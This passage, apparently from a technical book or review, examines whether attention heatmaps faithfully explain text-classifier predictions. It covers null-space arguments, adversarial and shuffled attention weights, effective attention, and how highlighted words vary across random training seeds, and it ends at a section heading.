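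In a further experiment, Bai and colleagues tested how a shortcut affects L2X, an explainer that uses attention to select a few words from a text (ten for IMDB). A selection passes if the classifier being explained gives the same answer from these words as from the full text. Ordinary L2X passed in 89.2 per cent of cases. When the explainer also received the classifier's answer as input, which should have helped, the rate fell to 48.8 per cent, no better than chance. The explainer now tended to select words such as "and", along with rare words that it could not tell apart. Because it already had the answer, it could encode it in the choice of words, using a code that its own later layers had learned but the classifier had not. Random pretraining raised the rate to 97.1 per cent, and instance weighting raised it to 94.3 per cent.

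The two methods fail in different circumstances. Random pretraining must cover an enormous number of possible patterns, most of them useless. This is feasible for reviews, where a few random words often reveal the sentiment, but less so for images of handwritten digits, which a few random pixels seldom identify. On images of the digits 3 and 8, random pretraining lowered the explainer's rate from 94.9 to 66.3 per cent, while instance weighting raised it to 99.8. Instance weighting needs an accurate estimate of how well the pattern predicts the label, which keeps changing as attention trains. It also assumes that the text affects the choice of pattern only through its label. On Yelp reviews, instance weighting reached 87.7 per cent, slightly below the 88.2 that ordinary L2X reached without the extra input. Random pretraining reached 99.0.

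## Why one prediction is compatible with many attention patterns

A classifier can produce the same output, −0.97, for the review "the film was surprisingly dull" whether its attention gives the most weight to "dull" or to "the". This is possible because the output is a single number, and many combinations of the five attention weights can produce it.

A text with $T$ words has $T$ attention weights. They must sum to 1 and, if the contributions $u_t$ stay fixed, they must also satisfy $\sum_t a_t u_t = f - b$. These two equations leave $T - 2$ independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the output. That is 3 directions for the example and 177 for a review of 179 tokens, the average length in the IMDB data that Jain and Wallace used. With $C$ labels instead of two, $T - C$ directions remain.

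The weights also can't be negative, which can tightly limit the possible patterns. In the example, only "dull" has a negative contribution, so every pattern with an output of −0.97 must give it between 0.486 and 0.571 of the attention. Another word can still be highlighted more strongly than "dull" in the heatmap. The weights can vary much more when the encoder has given several words the same evidence. If "surprisingly" and "dull" had equal contributions, any amount of attention could be moved from one to the other without changing the output.

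### The null space of a transformer head

A transformer head outputs a vector, so its attention weights have to satisfy more equations. Let $a$ be one row of the head's attention table and $V$ the matrix with one value vector per token, each $d_v$ numbers long. The head's output at the position for that row is $aV$. In BERT, a widely used pre-trained transformer, $d_v$ is 64.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that these equations still leave the weights undetermined in longer texts. The rank of $V$, the number of its rows that are linearly independent, is at most $d_v$. If $T > d_v$, there are therefore at least $T - d_v$ independent directions $x$ for which $xV = 0$. Together they span the left null space of $V$, and adding any of them to the attention weights has no effect on the output:

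$$(a + x)V = aV$$

For $a + x$ to be a valid attention pattern, the entries of $x$ must sum to zero, which costs one dimension. No weight may become negative either. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough multiple of $x$ always meets this condition, and the largest permitted multiple is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{i:\,x_i<0} \frac{a_i}{|x_i|}$$

A text of 128 tokens thus has at least 63 free directions in every row of every head.

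The proof guarantees infinitely many other patterns, but they may all have the same top word. If $x$ takes weight from a token that has almost none, $\lambda_{\max}$ is tiny and the pattern can hardly change in that direction. A text of fewer than 64 tokens usually has no null space, so the head's output determines the attention weights. The prediction still doesn't determine them, because the later layers reduce the head's output to a label and many outputs lead to the same label.

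### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed splitting each row of weights into a part inside the null space and a part at right angles to it. They called the second part effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, explain how to compute it. A singular value decomposition of $V$, a standard matrix factorisation, supplies perpendicular vectors $z_1, \dots, z_k$ of length 1 that span the null space. The calculation then subtracts the part of $a$ that lies along them:

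$$a^{\perp} = a - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle a, z_j \rangle\, z_j$$

The five-word example illustrates this if each token's contribution serves as a value vector of length 1. The last row of the table shows a variant that also keeps the sum of the weights at 1.

| | the | film | was | surprisingly | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention weights | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Alternative with the same output | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
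| Effective attention of either pattern | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| Variant with sum 1, of either pattern | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

Both patterns have the same effective attention, in which "dull" clearly has the largest weight. Two of the weights are negative and the total is 0.32, so the weights are no longer proportions. Brunner and colleagues acknowledged that weights could be negative and suggested that the sign might be informative. It is informative in this example, because "film" and "surprisingly" count against the label.

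Effective attention depends only on the value vectors and the head's output, so it is the same for any two patterns with the same output and can't be used to determine which one the model used. Suppose two tokens have identical value vectors, and the model gives one of them 0.6 of the attention and the other almost none. If no other value vector is involved in the null space, effective attention assigns 0.3 to each. This is a reasonable way to show which tokens could have supplied the output, but a heatmap is normally meant to show which ones did.

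Effective attention is also slow to compute because each of BERT's 144 heads needs a separate decomposition. Sun and Marasović found that evaluation time roughly doubled, from 11 to 21 minutes on the largest of their five tasks.

They compared the two kinds of attention in BERT classifiers. First they sorted 1,000 attention tables by visual pattern, using an image classifier that other researchers had trained on 400 hand-labelled tables. Vertical stripes mostly mean that many tokens attend to a delimiter, such as the separator token BERT places at the end of each sentence. The share of tables with stripes, with or without a diagonal, fell from 43 to 14 per cent on a textual entailment task and from 47 to 17 per cent on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases. On SST-2, a version of the Treebank film-review sentences, it fell only from 18 to 15 per cent.

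In the CLS row of the last layer, the separator was among the top two token types by raw attention on four of the five tasks. With effective attention, it lost this prominence on every task except SST-2, and nouns, verbs and other linguistic features gained weight. Sun and Marasović therefore recommend effective attention for studying transformers.

The MRPC result is odd, however, because many MRPC examples are below the 64-token limit, where raw and effective attention should normally coincide. Brunner and colleagues counted an average of 58 tokens per example in the development set. One possible reason for the result is padding, the filler tokens that bring all texts to the same length. Sun and Marasović state the null-space condition for the maximum input length, which they set to 128 in training, but the relevant length is that of the text itself. If $V$ includes the filler positions,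 even a very short text has a large null space, and effective attention can put weight on positions the model cannot attend to. The image classifier was also trained on raw attention tables, which, unlike effective attention, cannot contain negative numbers. The shift away from separators is plausible, but these percentages probably overstate it for short texts.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, object that effective attention breaks the probability constraints. They argue that negative weights make poor explanations because they are hard to interpret as a mixture of tokens. They add a column of ones to $V$ before projecting, so the weights still sum to 1, and call the result efficient attention (the last row of the table above).

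They also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but it can be. Suppose three tokens have values 1, 0 and −1 and attention weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Projecting these weights gives 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The proof uses induction on the number of weights, and it removes the last weight of a longer text without accounting for the fact that the remaining ones no longer sum to 1. Efficient attention is unique and sums to 1, but it is not always a probability distribution because it can be negative.

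Naim and Asher want uniqueness because they think a faithful explanation must support the claim that different attention would have given a different prediction. Projection only partly achieves this. By construction, two different efficient patterns for the same text produce different head outputs, but the predicted label may still be the same.

### Patterns that a head can compute

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, raise a different objection to the null-space argument. A head has to compute its attention weights from queries and keys of length $d_k$, so its table of scores has rank at most $d_k$, which is also 64 in a standard transformer. An alternative attention table is possible only if a score table within this rank limit could generate it.

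Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on IMDB reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, using the null space to build 1,000 random alternatives for each review. Every alternative required a score table of full rank, above the limit of 64, so the head could not have produced any of them. From this they infer that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues suggested, and that smaller keys should make them more identifiable still. But they offer this conclusion as a postulate, and random sampling is a weak way to look for low-rank tables because they are rare among all tables.

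Besides, the rank limit applies to the whole attention table, whereas their classifier has one layer and uses only the output at the first token, which depends on a single row. Even with $d_k = 1$, that row can have any positive weights if the query is 1 and each token's key is the logarithm of its desired weight. So unless the keys are also fixed, the rank limit rules out few of the alternatives that matter for such a classifier's highlight.

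Bhardwaj and colleagues' more robust remedy is to enlarge the value vectors from 64 to 512 numbers, to match the maximum text length of 512 tokens, and to add the heads' outputs together instead of concatenating them. In practice, the null space stayed empty only up to about 380 tokens. They attribute the shortfall to the similarity of words that occur together, which makes some value vectors combinations of others.

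With keys of length 64, the modified transformer was more accurate than the standard one on all ten classification datasets, for example by 87.7 to 80.3 per cent on IMDB. With keys of length 1, the two were close on most datasets, at 88.8 and 88.4 per cent on IMDB. The modified version has more parameters, which may account for part of its lead. This comparison does not show that its highlights are more faithful, and a unique set of weights can still highlight an irrelevant word.

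### Shuffled and adversarial weights

The counting argument shows that other patterns exist. Jain and Wallace tested how different they can be in trained classifiers. They used seven binary classification datasets, question-answering data and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classification texts ranged from Treebank sentences averaging 19 tokens to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000. Most of the classifiers had a bidirectional recurrent encoder. In both experiments, they computed the encoder states once and then replaced only the attention weights.

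The permutation experiment shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For two labels, the change is the difference in predicted probability. In the film review where the model attended to "waste", the median change was 0.006. It was also small for many other texts, even when one word had held most of the attention before the shuffle.

Shuffling sometimes changes the prediction. If "the" and "dull" exchange their weights in the example, the output rises to −0.04 and the probability of "positive" goes from 27 to 49 per cent. Jain and Wallace found that moving the attention also changed the prediction a great deal in discharge summaries of patients with diabetes. They suggest that a few words identify these patients almost by themselves. Summaries without such words were much less sensitive, and they regard the diabetes result as an exception.

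The second experiment searched deliberately for weights as different as possible from the model's own. For each text, an optimiser looked for $k$ patterns $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(k)}$ that solve

$$\max \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}[a^{(i)}, a] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}[a^{(i)}, a^{(j)}]$$

while keeping each prediction within $\varepsilon$ of the original, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for classification and 0.05 for question answering. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical patterns and about 0.69 for patterns with no word in common. The two patterns for the "dull" sentence have a JSD of 0.23. In practice, the optimiser did not enforce the limit strictly but added a heavy penalty for exceeding it, and Jain and Wallace then discarded patterns that still violated it.

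In most datasets, many texts had alternative attention patterns with a JSD close to the maximum. Texts in which one word had a very high weight were only slightly harder to manipulate. Diabetes patients' summaries were again an exception.

The tolerance of 0.01 in probability allows a wide range of outputs when the classifier is very confident. The classifier gave the "waste" review a 1 per cent probability of being positive, which corresponds to an output of about −4.6. Any output below −3.9 keeps the probability under 2 per cent, within the tolerance, so the adversarial weights only had to keep the output below that level. At least for texts like this one, some of the freedom found in the experiment comes from the flattening of the probability scale near 0 and 1.

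Jain and Wallace weakened their claim between versions. In the first, they argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction. In the published version, they deny only that the model's weights are a unique explanation. They also concede that the adversarial weights may be unlikely given the model's attention parameters, and that one prediction may have several plausible explanations.

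### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) centred their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, on that concession. They accept the separate finding that attention agrees poorly with gradient and leave-one-out scores, but dispute the argument from alternative weights. The attention parameters were trained together with the rest of the classifier, and one set of parameters has to produce the weights for every text. Jain and Wallace disconnected the weights from these parameters and chose new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter find it unsurprising that the search succeeded, since 179 numbers were being combined into one. In their view, attention offers an explanation, and the existence of another does not make it false.

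They proposed four tests, which they ran on Jain and Wallace's data with a bidirectional LSTM, a common type of recurrent network.

**Uniform weights.** If a classifier works equally well when every word has the same weight, its learned weights explain little. Forcing equal weights lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, from 0.938 to 0.899 on a second medical task about anaemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. The loss was below 0.01 on the Treebank and on both news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets and kept the Treebank as a borderline case. The small loss on the news datasets weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence from them, because changing the weights should have little effect where attention is unnecessary, but it does little to defend the heatmaps for those tasks.

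Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different random seeds and measured how much their attention patterns differed from the base model's. The Treebank patterns were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, however, the patterns varied so much between ordinary training runs that the adversarial ones looked less remarkable. This is a fair criticism of the adversarial experiment, but it also gives readers of a heatmap a new reason to doubt it, because the variation arose in normal training without anyone searching for it.

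**Frozen weights in a simpler model.** If attention marks informative words, its weights should help a model that cannot use context. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with a small network that processes each word separately, and fixed each text's attention weights in advance for both training and testing. The table shows the F1 scores for each source of weights. The adversarial weights come from the fourth test.

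| Source of weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights beat those the small network learned itself on all four datasets. The adversarial weights were worse than equal weights on the Treebank and IMDB. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception, anaemia, to the data and to adversarial weights that were closer to the original ones there. They conclude that trained attention has learned something meaningful about words that an adversary can't easily imitate.

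The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the test does not separate real information about which words matter from the combinatorial shortcut that Bai and colleagues demonstrated. The LSTM processes the whole text before it assigns the weights, so the small network could score well partly through this shortcut.

The low scores of the adversarial weights are harder to interpret. With the same setting, the adversarial LSTM itself reached an F1 score of 0.905 on IMDB, but the small network reached only 0.700 using the LSTM's weights. The LSTM's state at an unimportant word can contain evidence from neighbouring words, whereas the small network has only the word itself. The adversarial weights may therefore be faithful to the LSTM, correctly describing where it gets its evidence, and still be of little use to another model because they are a poor guide to which words matter.

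**Training an adversary.** For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model $\mathcal{M}_a$ to make the same predictions as the base model $\mathcal{M}_b$ with different attention. Its loss on each text was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(a_a \,\|\, a_b)$$

where TVD is the difference between the predictions, KL is another measure of how far apart two patterns are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the model gains by moving its attention away. Unlike Jain and Wallace's weights, these come from a single set of parameters that has to work for all texts. The table gives the F1 score, followed by the average JSD from the base model's attention.

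| | $\lambda = 0$ | Best F1 with JSD above 0.4 | $\lambda = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.779 / 0.098 | 0.775 / 0.409 | 0.690 / 0.646 |
| Anaemia | 0.936 / 0.056 | 0.942 / 0.481 | 0.938 / 0.576 |
| Treebank | 0.816 / 0.075 | 0.823 / 0.514 | 0.815 / 0.623 |
| IMDB | 0.906 / 0.043 | 0.906 / 0.405 | 0.905 / 0.615 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that Jain and Wallace's per-text search makes attention look much easier to change than it is. In one IMDB example, the search put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1. On most datasets, the trained adversary's predictions also changed more than the search's did at the same distance from the original attention.

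But the table supports Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. On three of the four datasets, a trained model reached a JSD of 0.58 or more, out of a maximum of 0.69, with almost no loss in F1. On IMDB, the average change in predicted probability was 0.022, compared with 0.011 for a model that only had to imitate the predictions. Diabetes is the only dataset where moving attention that far substantially reduced F1. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves write that the result should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

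In the $\lambda = 0$ column, the model was trained only to imitate the base model's predictions, and its attention ended up close to the base model's, with a JSD below 0.1 on every dataset. Gradient descent can find parameters for a very different pattern if the loss rewards one, but imitating the predictions alone did not produce one. Jain and Wallace's experiments refute a common reading of the heatmap, that the classifier could only have reached its label by concentrating on the highlighted words. We can't use them to predict what ordinary training will do.

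### What other texts add

One output does not determine the attention weights, but the outputs on many different inputs may. This is a mathematical parallel to Wiegreffe and Pinter's insistence on a single set of parameters. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) gives a procedure for determining the weights of one layer with one head, whose input is a sequence of vectors with $d$ components.

The procedure first feeds in $d$ sequences of one vector each. A single vector gets all the attention, so the outputs show what each component contributes. The procedure then feeds in one longer sequence that contains a zero vector and all $d$ test vectors. The attention weights are now the only unknowns, so the procedure can solve for them. The logarithms of their ratios give the scores, and $d + 1$ runs are enough. This requires that the contributions be linearly independent, that the input can be any vector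 rather than a real word, and that the whole output vector is visible rather than just a label. Nobody could audit an ordinary review classifier this way, but the procedure shows that a model can have a definite attention pattern even though no single prediction reveals it.

The attention parameters are ambiguous, but often harmlessly. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) points out that a head's scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse leaves every score unchanged. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) adds that no training data can distinguish between the resulting pairs of matrices. Two models that differ only in this way have identical attention weights, so their highlights are the same on every text.

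With several heads, different attention parameters can produce the same predictions but different word highlights. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that heads with the same score matrix can divide their combined contribution in any proportion without changing the output. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that, after merging such heads and removing those whose combined contribution is zero, the outputs on all possible inputs identify the remaining heads.

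A heatmap that averages attention over heads leaves out this merging. Suppose one attention pattern gives "dull" 0.6 and "the" 0.2, and a second gives them 0.2 and 0.6. A model with two heads of the first kind and one of the second has averages of 0.47 for "dull" and 0.33 for "the", so the heatmap highlights "dull". A model with one head of the first kind and two of the second has the reverse averages, so the heatmap highlights "the". The two models can still compute the same output for every text, because two identical heads can each supply half of what a single head would. Training is unlikely to produce exact duplicates, but a head that contributes almost nothing to the output has a similar effect, since its pattern counts as much in the average as any other head's.

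## How highlighted words change between training runs

Many attention patterns can produce the same prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's retrained diabetes classifiers showed that training does not always arrive at the same one. Every classifier in use comes from one particular random seed, and another seed would usually have worked just as well. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, therefore asked whether a highlight describes a single trained model or all models trained in the same way.

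### What the seed decides

When developers train a classifier from scratch, the seed determines the initial parameter values, the order of the training texts, and which units dropout temporarily switches off during training. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained transformer, involves less randomness. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) started every run from the same French model, CamemBERT, so the seed determined only the initial values of the small output layer, the text order, and the dropout.

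These text studies vary all the sources of randomness at once. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated them by training sets of 100 models that differed only in initial values, data order or dropout. On tabular data, varying the initial values generally changed the most important features more than varying the other two. On images, the three differed less. This ranking may not hold for fine-tuned transformers and would need testing, because most of their parameters start from the same values in every run.

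A fair comparison of highlights needs models of similar quality. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues trained 200 models to tell news articles from opinion pieces, and their accuracies ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 per cent. To find a set with no clear winner, they compared the best accuracy $a$ in the set with the worst, $b$:

$$z = \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}, \qquad p = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test articles. Models counted as equivalent if $z$ was below 1.96. The 100 most accurate models scored between 95.4 and 96.6 per cent on 1,000 articles, which gives $z = 1.94$. A larger test set would make smaller differences significant, so fewer of the 200 models would count as equivalent.

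Equivalent models can still label individual texts differently. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an English transformer, with five seeds. On a set of yes/no questions the accuracies were all close to 85 per cent, but two models gave the same answer only 94.8 per cent of the time. (Their more dramatic figure for MRPC can't be right: two models that average 90 per cent accuracy can't both be correct on only 52 per cent of the examples, since the overlap must be at least 80.)

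If one model labels a text "news" and another labels it "opinion", their highlights should differ because they support different conclusions. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues therefore compared highlights only on texts that all the models label alike. This excludes the most ambiguous texts, where highlights may be less stable.

### Measuring the disagreement

Relative entropy compares two complete attention patterns $a$ and $a'$ for the same text. It is the KL measure from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training:

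$$\mathcal{H} = \sum_t a_t \log \frac{a_t}{a'_t}$$

In the review "the film was surprisingly dull", one model gives "dull" a weight of 0.54 and "surprisingly" a weight of 0.20. If a model trained from a second seed swaps these two weights, the natural logarithm of their ratio is about 1, so the relative entropy is about 0.54 − 0.20 = 0.34. Relative entropy is 0 for identical patterns and has no upper limit. If the second model gave "dull" a weight of 0.001, that word alone would add 3.4.

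Jaccard distance ignores the sizes of the weights and compares only the sets $A$ and $B$ of most important words:

$$\mathcal{J} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Madhyastha and Jain used the top 20 per cent of the words. In the five-word review that is one word, "dull" for one seed and "surprisingly" for the other, so the distance is 100 per cent. With the top two words, both sets contain "dull" and "surprisingly" and the distance is 0, so the cut-off can decide the result in a short text. In a 50-word review each set has ten words. If six are the same, the two sets contain 14 different words between them, and the distance is 1 − 6/14, or 57 per cent, even though the models share more than half of their top words.

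With 100 models there are 4,950 pairs to compare. The mean correlation with the mean explanation, which Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, recommend, needs only one comparison per model. If $r_i$ is the list of saliency scores that model $i$ gives to the words of a text, and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average list of the other models, then

$$\text{MCWME} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{corr}(r_i, \bar r_{-i})$$

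for $m$ models. A value of 1 means that all the models agree on the relative importance of the words, and unrelated scores give a value near 0. Leaving out model $i$ prevents it from being compared partly with itself.

A model's correlation with the average of many others is higher than its correlation with any single one, because averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each model. If every pair of models has correlation $\rho$ and all their scores have the same variance, the correlation with the average is about $\sqrt{\rho}$. A value of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two models, which is closer to what a developer would notice after retraining once.

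Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert prefer the correlation between models' scores to an earlier measure, the signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the variance of the words' average scores, and the noise is the variance of each word's score across seeds, averaged over the words. Suppose two models score four words (1, 3, 1, 3) and (3, 5, 3, 5). Both give the second and fourth words higher scores, and the correlation between the models is 1. Swapping their scores for the first word gives (3, 3, 1, 3) and (1, 5, 3, 5). Each word's average and variance are unchanged, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same, but the correlation falls to 0.17.

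Adding a constant to all of one model's scores does not change the correlation, so it misses such shifts. It also doesn't show which words cause the disagreement. For individual texts, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert therefore add box plots showing the range of scores each word received.

### Recurrent and convolutional classifiers

Madhyastha and Jain reused Jain and Wallace's classifiers and much of their data. Half of the models used a bidirectional LSTM as the encoder, and half used a convolutional network (CNN), which computes each state from a short run of neighbouring words. They trained every configuration with 10 seeds and repeated part of the attention experiment with 100.

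In one example, two CNN classifiers both identified a text's sentiment correctly and confidently while attending to entirely different words. Across all the experiments, Madhyastha and Jain report that 40 to 60 per cent of the most important units differed between seeds. If this is a Jaccard distance, as seems likely, two models still shared 57 to 75 per cent of their top words. Two random selections of a fifth of the words would have a distance of about 89 per cent, so the highlights were unstable but overlapped much more than they would by chance.

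Relative entropy was lowest on the Treebank sentences and highest on the discharge summaries for the diabetes task, which fits what Wiegreffe and Pinter found on the same two datasets. Text length could explain some of the gap, because relative entropy can go higher in longer texts and the summaries are far longer than the Treebank sentences. But the anaemia summaries are even longer than the diabetes ones, and attention on them was more stable, so length can't be the whole reason. The LSTM classifiers were somewhat less stable than the CNNs.

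Results from the other two families of saliency methods also varied between training runs. Gradient scores, which Madhyastha and Jain computed back through the attention step, varied in much the same way as the attention weights. LIME's top words changed too, on AG News and the Treebank, but part of that variation may not come from training, because LIME deletes words at random and can give different results for the same model. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) likewise reports that models differing only in their initial parameters rank words differently.

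Madhyastha and Jain did not limit the comparison to equally accurate models. On the diabetes task, the CNN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.26 percentage points, so some seeds produced clearly better classifiers than others. A better classifier may well use different words, which would add to the measured disagreement.

### Averaging the parameters during training

Their remedy reduces the influence of chance on the final parameters. Gradient descent changes the parameters $W$ after every batch of 32 texts, and each change depends partly on which texts happen to be in the batch. Aggressive stochastic weight averaging ("weight" here means any parameter) keeps a running average alongside:

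$$\bar W \leftarrow \bar W + \frac{W - \bar W}{n+1}$$

where $n$ counts the batches so far. After each pass through the training texts, the method replaces $W$ with $\bar W$, and training continues from there. Ordinary weight averaging begins only when training is nearly finished, but this version averages from the start. A variant updates the average only when the latest parameter change is larger than recent ones.

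The table gives the CNN's mean test accuracy over ten seeds, in per cent, with the standard deviation.

| | Ordinary training | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.8 ± 0.79 | 90.2 ± 0.25 |
| Diabetes | 87.4 ± 2.26 | 85.9 ± 0.25 |
| Treebank | 82.0 ± 1.01 | 82.5 ± 0.39 |
| Anaemia | 90.6 ± 0.98 | 91.9 ± 0.20 |
| AG News | 95.5 ± 0.23 | 96.0 ± 0.11 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 84.6 ± 2.65 | 84.4 ± 0.54 |

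The standard deviation of accuracy fell by 72 per cent on average, and Madhyastha and Jain give this figure as the gain in robustness. They report the effect on attention separately, and in one of their comparisons the average relative entropy between seeds fell by about 60 per cent. Gradient and LIME scores also became more consistent.

Madhyastha and Jain describe the loss of performance as almost zero, which is true of most of the table, but mean accuracy on the diabetes task dropped by 1.5 points. They also measured only whether the runs agreed, so the relative entropy between ten classifiers would be zero even if averaging led them all to the same irrelevant word.

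### Fine-tuned transformers

The transformer studies explain predictions with relevance propagation instead of raw attention weights. This method divides the output among the units of the layer below according to their contributions, then repeats the division layer by layer until every word has a share. The studies use a version that combines the attention tables with gradients. Their results therefore show how a score based on the whole network varies, and attention weights could be more or less stable. Because the method always gives the same scores for the same model and text, any variation between seeds comes from training.

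Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues examined two news texts, of 49 and 51 tokens. They randomly paired the explanations from the 100 most accurate models and found that the paired scores had a correlation of 0.15 for the first text and 0.42 for the second. The correlations were 0.15 and 0.39 with all 200 models, and 0.18 and 0.47 with the best 50. Restricting the comparison to models of similar accuracy made little difference, so weak models cannot be the main cause of the disagreement.

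For example, three of the models correctly labelled an article about a parliamentary motion as news but highlighted different words. Two highlighted mostly punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the third highlighted nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". A reader would conclude that the first two models rely on style and the third on subject matter.

The highlighted words also depend on how much of the model is trained. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert compared fully fine-tuned models with models in which they trained only the output layer. For a 51-word text, they listed the seven highest-scoring words from each of 100 models. The lists from the partly trained models contained only ten different words in all, while those from the fully trained models included most of the text. This is expected if the seed can affect only the parameters that training changes,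 but it doesn't show which kind of highlight is more faithful.

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues also built a logistic regression classifier on 19 features, such as the proportion of adjectives. Its training has a single solution, so its explanations are identical whatever the seed. Its accuracy was 88.9 per cent, at least four percentage points below that of any of the transformers.

### Texts with a planted deciding word

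In real articles, nobody knows which words a model ought to use. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, therefore generated 10,000 ten-word sentences in which a name determined the class. Sentences in one class contained "John", and those in the other had "James" in its place. They fine-tuned 200 RoBERTa models and selected 100 equivalent ones, all with perfect accuracy. For 80 texts, they calculated the mean correlation between the models' explanations and the mean explanation.

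Agreement was almost perfect, and nearly all the relevance went to the name. When the researchers trained and tested on the same sentences with the words shuffled, agreement was slightly lower in every comparison but one. They suspect that the transformer picks up weak relations between words that have no bearing on the label, and that these relations show up in the relevance propagation results.

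They then replaced "James" with a random word, so the sentences in the second class shared only the absence of "John". The models still classified every sentence correctly. The explanations remained stable for sentences with "John", but the measure fell to about 0.7 for those without it. A heatmap can colour only words that are present, so it could not show that the label for these sentences depended on a missing word.

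The value is 0.7, well above 0. The models fairly consistently gave somewhat higher relevance to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Agreement between seeds can therefore come from biases in the architecture or the method, even when no word in the text identifies the class.

Loncour and colleagues also compared two real tasks. Models that sorted arXiv abstracts into astrophysics and number theory reached 99.8 per cent accuracy, while the news and opinion models reached about 96 per cent. The arXiv models' explanations were also more stable. The researchers attribute this to vocabulary, since many words occur in only one of the two sciences. That is plausible but untested, because the tasks also differ in language and text length (148 tokens on average against 339). Differences between tasks affected stability more than differences between classes,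 and word order affected it least.

### Comparison with human readers

People who agree on a label may also give different reasons for it. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, compared this variation with the variation between models, using ten French excerpts, five from news articles and five from opinion pieces. For each excerpt, 41 or 42 readers chose a label and used three colours to mark the words that had led them to it, from slightly to very important. The researchers then had 100 CamemBERT models, trained with different seeds, classify the same excerpts.

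People were more consistent with each other than the models were on the single most important word, but the models were often more consistent across all the words. Much of the models' consistency was therefore on words of low importance, and they were least consistent on the top few words, which are the only ones a highlight shows.

Consistency also depended on the label. With all the words included, the models' mean correlation with the mean explanation was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. Human readers, by contrast, were slightly more consistent on opinion pieces, perhaps because sarcasm and strong verbs are easier to point to than the neutral style of news. For the earlier pair of news texts, the correlations between models were 0.15 and 0.42, which by the square-root rule correspond to correlations with the mean explanation of about 0.4 and 0.65.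 The second is within the 0.6 to 0.8 range for news and the first is well below it, so stability evidently varies a good deal from text to text.

Highlighted words should be compared only between models that predict the same label, as one opinion piece showed. All 42 readers labelled it opinion, but 57 of the models classified it as news. The two groups of models had almost no top words in common. Those that predicted "news" gave the most relevance to a quoted sentence, while those that predicted "opinion" gave the most to the French idiom for being right.

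When Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues rounded the models' scores to the same four levels that people had used, the models agreed more on the top word and less over the whole text, which brought them closer to the human pattern. The researchers are cautious about this result because rounding creates ties, which can raise a correlation even when the models' behavior hasn't changed. The ten excerpts were also easy for people to label, because the researchers drew them from the 16 out of 60 that the first 26 readers had all labelled the same way.

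### Whether disagreement means error

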